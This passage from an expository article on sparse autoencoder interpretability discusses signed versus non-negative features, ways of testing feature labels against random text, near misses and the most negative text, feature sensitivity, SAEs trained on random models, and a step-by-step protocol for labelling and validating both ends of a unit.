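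The loss can even favour combining concepts whose directions are not quite opposite. Wieciech and colleagues calculated the cost for two equally important concepts that never occur together and whose directions have a cosine of $c$, where $c$ is zero or negative. The best single direction fails to capture this share of the two:

$$\frac{1+c}{2}$$

The loss from representing two directions with a single signed feature is zero if they are exact opposites and one half if they are perpendicular. If the directions for sonnets and car insurance had a cosine of −0.6, the loss would be 20 percent. The SAE could then use the freed feature for something else, and its total error could fall. The signed feature would have sonnets at one end and car insurance at the other because the two do not occur together and have sufficiently opposed directions. Wieciech and colleagues say that, in hindsight, the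 training incentive predicts the result of their audit.

### The case for one-sided features

Dorrell describes non-negativity as "a common but non-essential choice" that reflects the idea that a component should contribute in one direction. The idea is older than SAEs. Lee and Seung (1999) applied it to photographs of faces in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. Their method rebuilds each image as a weighted sum of components, with no negative numbers in the components or the weights. Many of the components looked like parts of a face, such as eyes or a mouth.

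Principal components analysis, which allows negative numbers, tends to represent images of faces with ghostly patterns that cover the whole face. Lee and Seung (2001) explain that it relies on some components removing what others have added. Such a component is hard to interpret alone, because much of what it adds may never appear in the final image.

The argument applies only partly to SAEs, because a standard SAE's decoder directions contain negative numbers, so one feature can still cancel part of another even though activations can't be negative. Banning negative activations still gives each feature a single effect, so it needs only one label. A signed feature needs two, and in most of the audited cases the label for one end would not have helped anyone guess the other.

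*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) makes a related argument about word vectors. People describe things mainly by the properties they have, and storing every property they lack, such as dogs' lack of wheels, would be wasteful. A one-sided feature for wheels is inactive on dogs. In a signed SAE, the feature could also be zero on dogs, but its negative activations would be available to represent an unrelated concept.

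Many concepts have no natural opposite to put on the negative side of a feature. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contrasts such as male and female from concepts such as "is an animal". It represents a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the corners of a shape instead of the ends of a line. If these four formed a regular tetrahedron, the directions from its center to any two corners would have a cosine of −1/3, and combining those two directions in one signed feature would lose a third of their squared length. There would also be no reason to pair mammals with fish rather than with birds.

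One-sided features suit such categories well. In Dorrell's analysis of ideal SAEs, categories are stable if no small change to their features would reduce the loss. Mutually exclusive categories are stable if their directions are perpendicular or if each category is absent from at least half of all tokens. Almost any specific topic meets the second condition.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose features, unlike AbsTopK's, ignore sign. It works with products of the vector's entries, which are the same for $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$. It therefore treats a direction and its opposite as one concept, for which a standard SAE would need two features. This saves a feature if both signs mean the same thing, but for a direction that separates "man" from "woman", it would discard the information about which of the two the vector represents,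 which AbsTopK keeps.

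## Testing a label against low-activating text

A theme that a reader notices in a unit's top-activating excerpts is only a guess about what the unit responds to. Low-activating text can show that the guess is too broad.

Suppose a feature is active only on wine reviews, and a reader is choosing between four labels for it. The table shows whether each label would lead the reader to expect activity on each of four other texts. The feature is inactive on all four texts, so every "yes" counts against the label.

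| Label | Football report | History of a vineyard | Beer review | Tax guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wine | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reviews | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wine reviews | No | No | No | No |

The football report represents inactive text picked at random, and the tax guide represents the text with the lowest pre-activation in the corpus. Each rules out only the label "English text". The vineyard history and the beer review are near misses, which resemble the active text but do not activate the feature. Both also rule out "English text", and in addition the vineyard history rules out "wine" and the beer review rules out "reviews".

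### Automatic labelling

Large SAEs have too many features for people to label, so language models do most of the labeling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline for this that they built at the research group EleutherAI. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and asked it for a short description of the pattern.

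All 40 excerpts activated the feature, so the labelling model received no low-activating text. The researchers used such text only to score the label. A language model was given the label and tried to pick out the activating excerpts from a mixture of 100 activating and 100 random inactive ones. In the "detection" test it judged whole excerpts, and in the "fuzzing" test it judged whether the right tokens were marked. Simulation, an older test, usually covered only excerpts where the unit was active. Paulo and colleagues argued that a label should mainly separate active from inactive text, because a feature is inactive on almost everything. Their labels had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

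The choice of active excerpts also affects the label and its score. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Using examples from the whole range of activations added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54.

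In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use low-activating text when they label features. Their toolkit uses SAE features to tag documents with properties, such as a casual tone, so researchers can compare or search large collections. To label a feature, they give a language model 10 random phrases that activate the feature and 10 that do not, and ask what is present in the first set. They mostly reused existing labels for an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.3 70B, and relabelled features where a bad label could mislead them.

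Ten inactive phrases can stop the labelling model from describing something common to the whole corpus, such as the style of chat messages, but they are unlikely to include a near miss. If text about wine makes up 1 percent of a corpus, ten random phrases contain none of it about 90 percent of the time.

### Random text, near misses and the most negative text

A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts can make a label look better than it is. Suppose a judge using the label accepts 90 percent of activating excerpts and 1 percent of non-activating ones. Its accuracy on the balanced test is about 95 percent. But if the feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 contains only 100 activating excerpts. The judge accepts 90 of these, along with 999 non-activating ones.

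Paulo and colleagues noted that random inactive text rarely contains the token on which a feature is active, so it cannot be used to tell whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggested using features with similar decoder directions to find near misses, but did not test the idea.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested feature labels against inactive text, using SAEs for eight language models. They labelled features from one set of articles and tested the labels on another. The inactive excerpts were either random or near misses, on which a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. They measured AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random activating excerpt above a random inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5. For randomly chosen features, the average was 0.70 to 0.83 with random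 inactive text and 0.64 to 0.71 with near misses. The labels therefore gave some information about where each feature stops being active, but testing on random text made them look more precise than they were.

The score also depends on which model writes the label. Delisle and Tan had two models write labels and judge each other's. With random inactive text, one pairing scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on the 100 most important features of standard SAEs for five of the models, and swapping the roles gave 0.59 to 0.67.

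Researchers can also test a feature without writing a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mixed four excerpts that activated a feature with one that did not, and tried to find the odd one out themselves. Their accuracy on 56 features was 65 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78 percent when the four activating excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. The odd excerpt had to activate some other feature, but these SAEs have 32 active features on every token, so almost any text would qualify, and the excerpt was closer to random text than to a near miss.

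In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, and the odd one differed only in activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51 percent of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Weakly activating excerpts may be too varied for a strong one to look out of place.

Researchers also have to check that supposedly inactive examples are inactive. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts protein structure, the target feature was active somewhere in the example meant to be inactive in 5.8 percent of trials. The problem was concentrated in frequently active features. For one feature it affected 22 of 24 trials, enough to make the feature look uninterpretable.

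The exact cut-off for "low" may matter less. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) compared three ways of dividing images into high and low sets for 64 neurons in an image model. The low set held either images with activations below half of the neuron's maximum or only images with zero activation, and the results differed little. None of the three divisions used negative activations.

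The most negative text is a poor contrast for labelling a standard SAE feature. It usually differs from the active text in many ways, so it rules out few labels that random text doesn't. It can also suggest a false contrast, such as "personal opinion as opposed to official information" for the wine-review feature. In a signed SAE or a gated neuron, strongly negative text is active and needs its own label. No published study appears to have compared labels written with each of the three kinds of low-activating text.

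### Feature sensitivity

A label can also fail because the feature is inactive on text that fits the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples.

The researchers collected 15 activating excerpts per feature, including the ten strongest, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the same properties. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't give the model a label, since early trials with labels produced fewer texts that activated the feature, probably because some labels were too general.

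The main test used an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It kept 2,061 of 10,000 features, those that had enough activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and stayed active on at least 90 percent of those excerpts after shortening. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

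Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance alone does not explain these results. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the ten texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 features would score 0.5 or less.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79 percent of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

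Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. In the Gemma Scope collection, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. The filters removed rare features and those that depend on long passages, so the averages don't include them.

The inactive text for a wine-review feature may include wine reviews. One possible cause is absorption by a narrower feature, perhaps one for reviews of Burgundy. Generated texts that fail to activate the feature are also difficult near misses, because people can hardly tell them from real examples.

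Researchers could use the same method on a negative end by having a language model write new texts like the bottom-activating examples and checking whether these score as low as the originals. If adult web pages score low only because they contain long keyword lists, new prose on the same subject should score close to normal. No published study appears to have tried this.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

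Even a label that passes these tests may describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with the fuzzing test. In many settings, labels for the random models' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer model.

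In a control experiment, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and labels scored close to chance. The SAEs evidently needed some regularity in their input, which the text itself could provide. Even in a model with entirely random weights, the token "wine" starts from the same vector each time, and the layers transform it consistently. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "wine" even though the model's weights hold no information about wine. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure in their input or even add to it, but they do not settle which effect matters more.

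The features of random models were simpler, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. If all of the activation is on "wine", $H$ is 0. If it is spread equally over ten different tokens, $H$ is about 3.3, using a base-2 logarithm. In trained models, $H$ rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay low because most features were active on one or a few tokens.

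The same calculation could serve as a first check on a bottom list. If the lowest value in all ten excerpts falls on the same word, that word alone may explain the theme. A list with varied words and a common meaning is better evidence that the model has learned something. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that SAEs find learned features in trained models, but they stress that it does not show that SAEs fail to find them.

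### Labelling and predicting each end

Suppose someone claims that a unit is high on formal writing and low on informal writing. The steps below can be used to test that claim for a signed SAE feature or a gated neuron. For a standard SAE feature, one would have to sort text by pre-activation or by projection on the decoder direction, and the final step would not test that ranking. Researchers have used most of these steps for other purposes, but no published study appears to have applied all of them to one unit.

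The test starts with the excerpts that have the highest and lowest activations, divided into two halves so that excerpts from the same document stay together. A labelling model writes a label for each end using only the first half. It should see one end at a time, because a model that sees both may invent a contrast. Choi and colleagues described the two signs of a neuron separately in this way. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* also keeps the signs separate, but uses no excerpts. Instead, a language model reads descriptions of a neuron's weights for one sign and summarises them in at most 50 words.

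The next step is to use the labels to predict the second half. Delisle and Tan's method is a good example to follow here, because they separate the articles and use one language model to write labels and another to judge them. The test should compare each end with text whose values are near zero, ideally on similar subjects. Asking a judge to tell the two ends apart is too easy, because it can succeed by recognising only one of them, as in the experiments with images.

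The number of excerpts matters when someone has searched many features for a good example. A judge who guesses on 20 excerpts, half of them from the bottom list, gets 15 or more right about 2 percent of the time. If 15 correct answers is the passing score, roughly 200 of 10,000 features with meaningless bottom lists would pass by luck. A feature picked because its short list looked striking therefore needs to be tested on fresh excerpts.

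Formality is also a matter of degree, so formal and informal text should differ across the whole range of activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable measure, which compares the full distributions of a unit's activations on different classes of text and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). For four kinds of news story, the average was 0.37 for individual entries of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors and 0.65 to 0.71 for SAE features. For the formality claim, formal text should also have the higher activations.

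### Other corpora and random directions

The next step is to repeat the test on another corpus. Paulo and colleagues obtained similar median detection scores with two corpora, 0.74 and 0.76, but the corpora differed in how many features they activated. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15 percent never activated in 10 million tokens of the first corpus, compared with 1 percent in the second, which was closer to the SAE's training data. A bottom list could also lose its theme if the new corpus contains little of the relevant text. Jiang and colleagues found that search results improved when they relabelled features with text similar to the collection they were searching, so a label can depend on the corpus used to produce it.

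Another useful check on an SAE feature is to train a second SAE and look for a close match. Delisle and Tan found that, in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

The labels should also do better than labels for random directions. A researcher can sort the same corpus by its projection on many random directions, label both ends of each, and put these labels through the same tests. In a similar comparison on activating text, Paulo and colleagues found that labels for an SAE with random weights had a median detection score of 0.54, barely above chance. Beating that baseline shows little, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones. An SAE trained on a random model, as in Heap and colleagues' study, is a harder baseline to beat. No published study appears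 to have used either kind of baseline to judge bottom lists.

Tokens with long vectors can distort this comparison too, and leaving out the first token does not always prevent it. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variation between activation vectors, mainly because of such tokens. Leaving out the first token reduced that direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing the direction from every vector before sorting is safer than leaving out the first token.

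### Matched sentences and interventions

Corpus tests cannot separate formality from everything that tends to accompany it, such as legal vocabulary or long sentences, but matched sentences can. A tester can write pairs that differ only in the contrasted word, such as "The children were tired" and "The kids were tired", and check whether the feature's value falls from the first to the second. Zhu and colleagues did this with "man" and "woman". A second set of pairs should change a word without changing the formality, to show how much substitution alone moves the value.

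The analysis must keep the sign of the difference in activation. *CE-Bench* (2025) compares a feature's average activation on two contrasting stories about one subject, but takes the absolute difference. This can show that a feature responds to the contrast, but not which story activates it more.

The last step is to raise and lower the unit's value while the model runs. Many interventions only raise or only lower it. Fereidouni and colleagues, for example, reduce activations towards zero to remove a concept, which cannot show what increasing them would do.

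Delisle and Tan's method raises some feature values and lowers others. They took pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as a singular and a plural verb, and changed a few features in one prompt to the values they had in the other. No feature takes a value that the encoder would not produce, so the method also works for standard features. They counted an edit as a success only if it switched the answer and a control edit did not. With five features changed, the success rate for verb agreement was about 77 percent in Gemma 2 2B. On a harder task, working out which person in a sentence receives something, it was never much above 12 percent in any model.

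The choice of features made a large difference. In GPT-2, features from the 50 ranked most important never switched the verb. After the researchers excluded features that partly followed the dominant direction, the success rate was 34 percent.

Both pushes should be equally strong, and random directions should again serve as a comparison. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much an intervention changes the model's predictions. They point out that a strong enough push can make a model produce the same output every time, which is easy to describe but gives little information about the feature. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, the effects of SAE features were easier to interpret than those of random ones.

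To support the claim about formality, one push would have to make the model's writing more formal and the other more informal, as judged by someone who does not know which push produced which text. Opposite effects on the output are not enough on their own, because Wieciech and colleagues found them in signed features whose two ends had unrelated themes.
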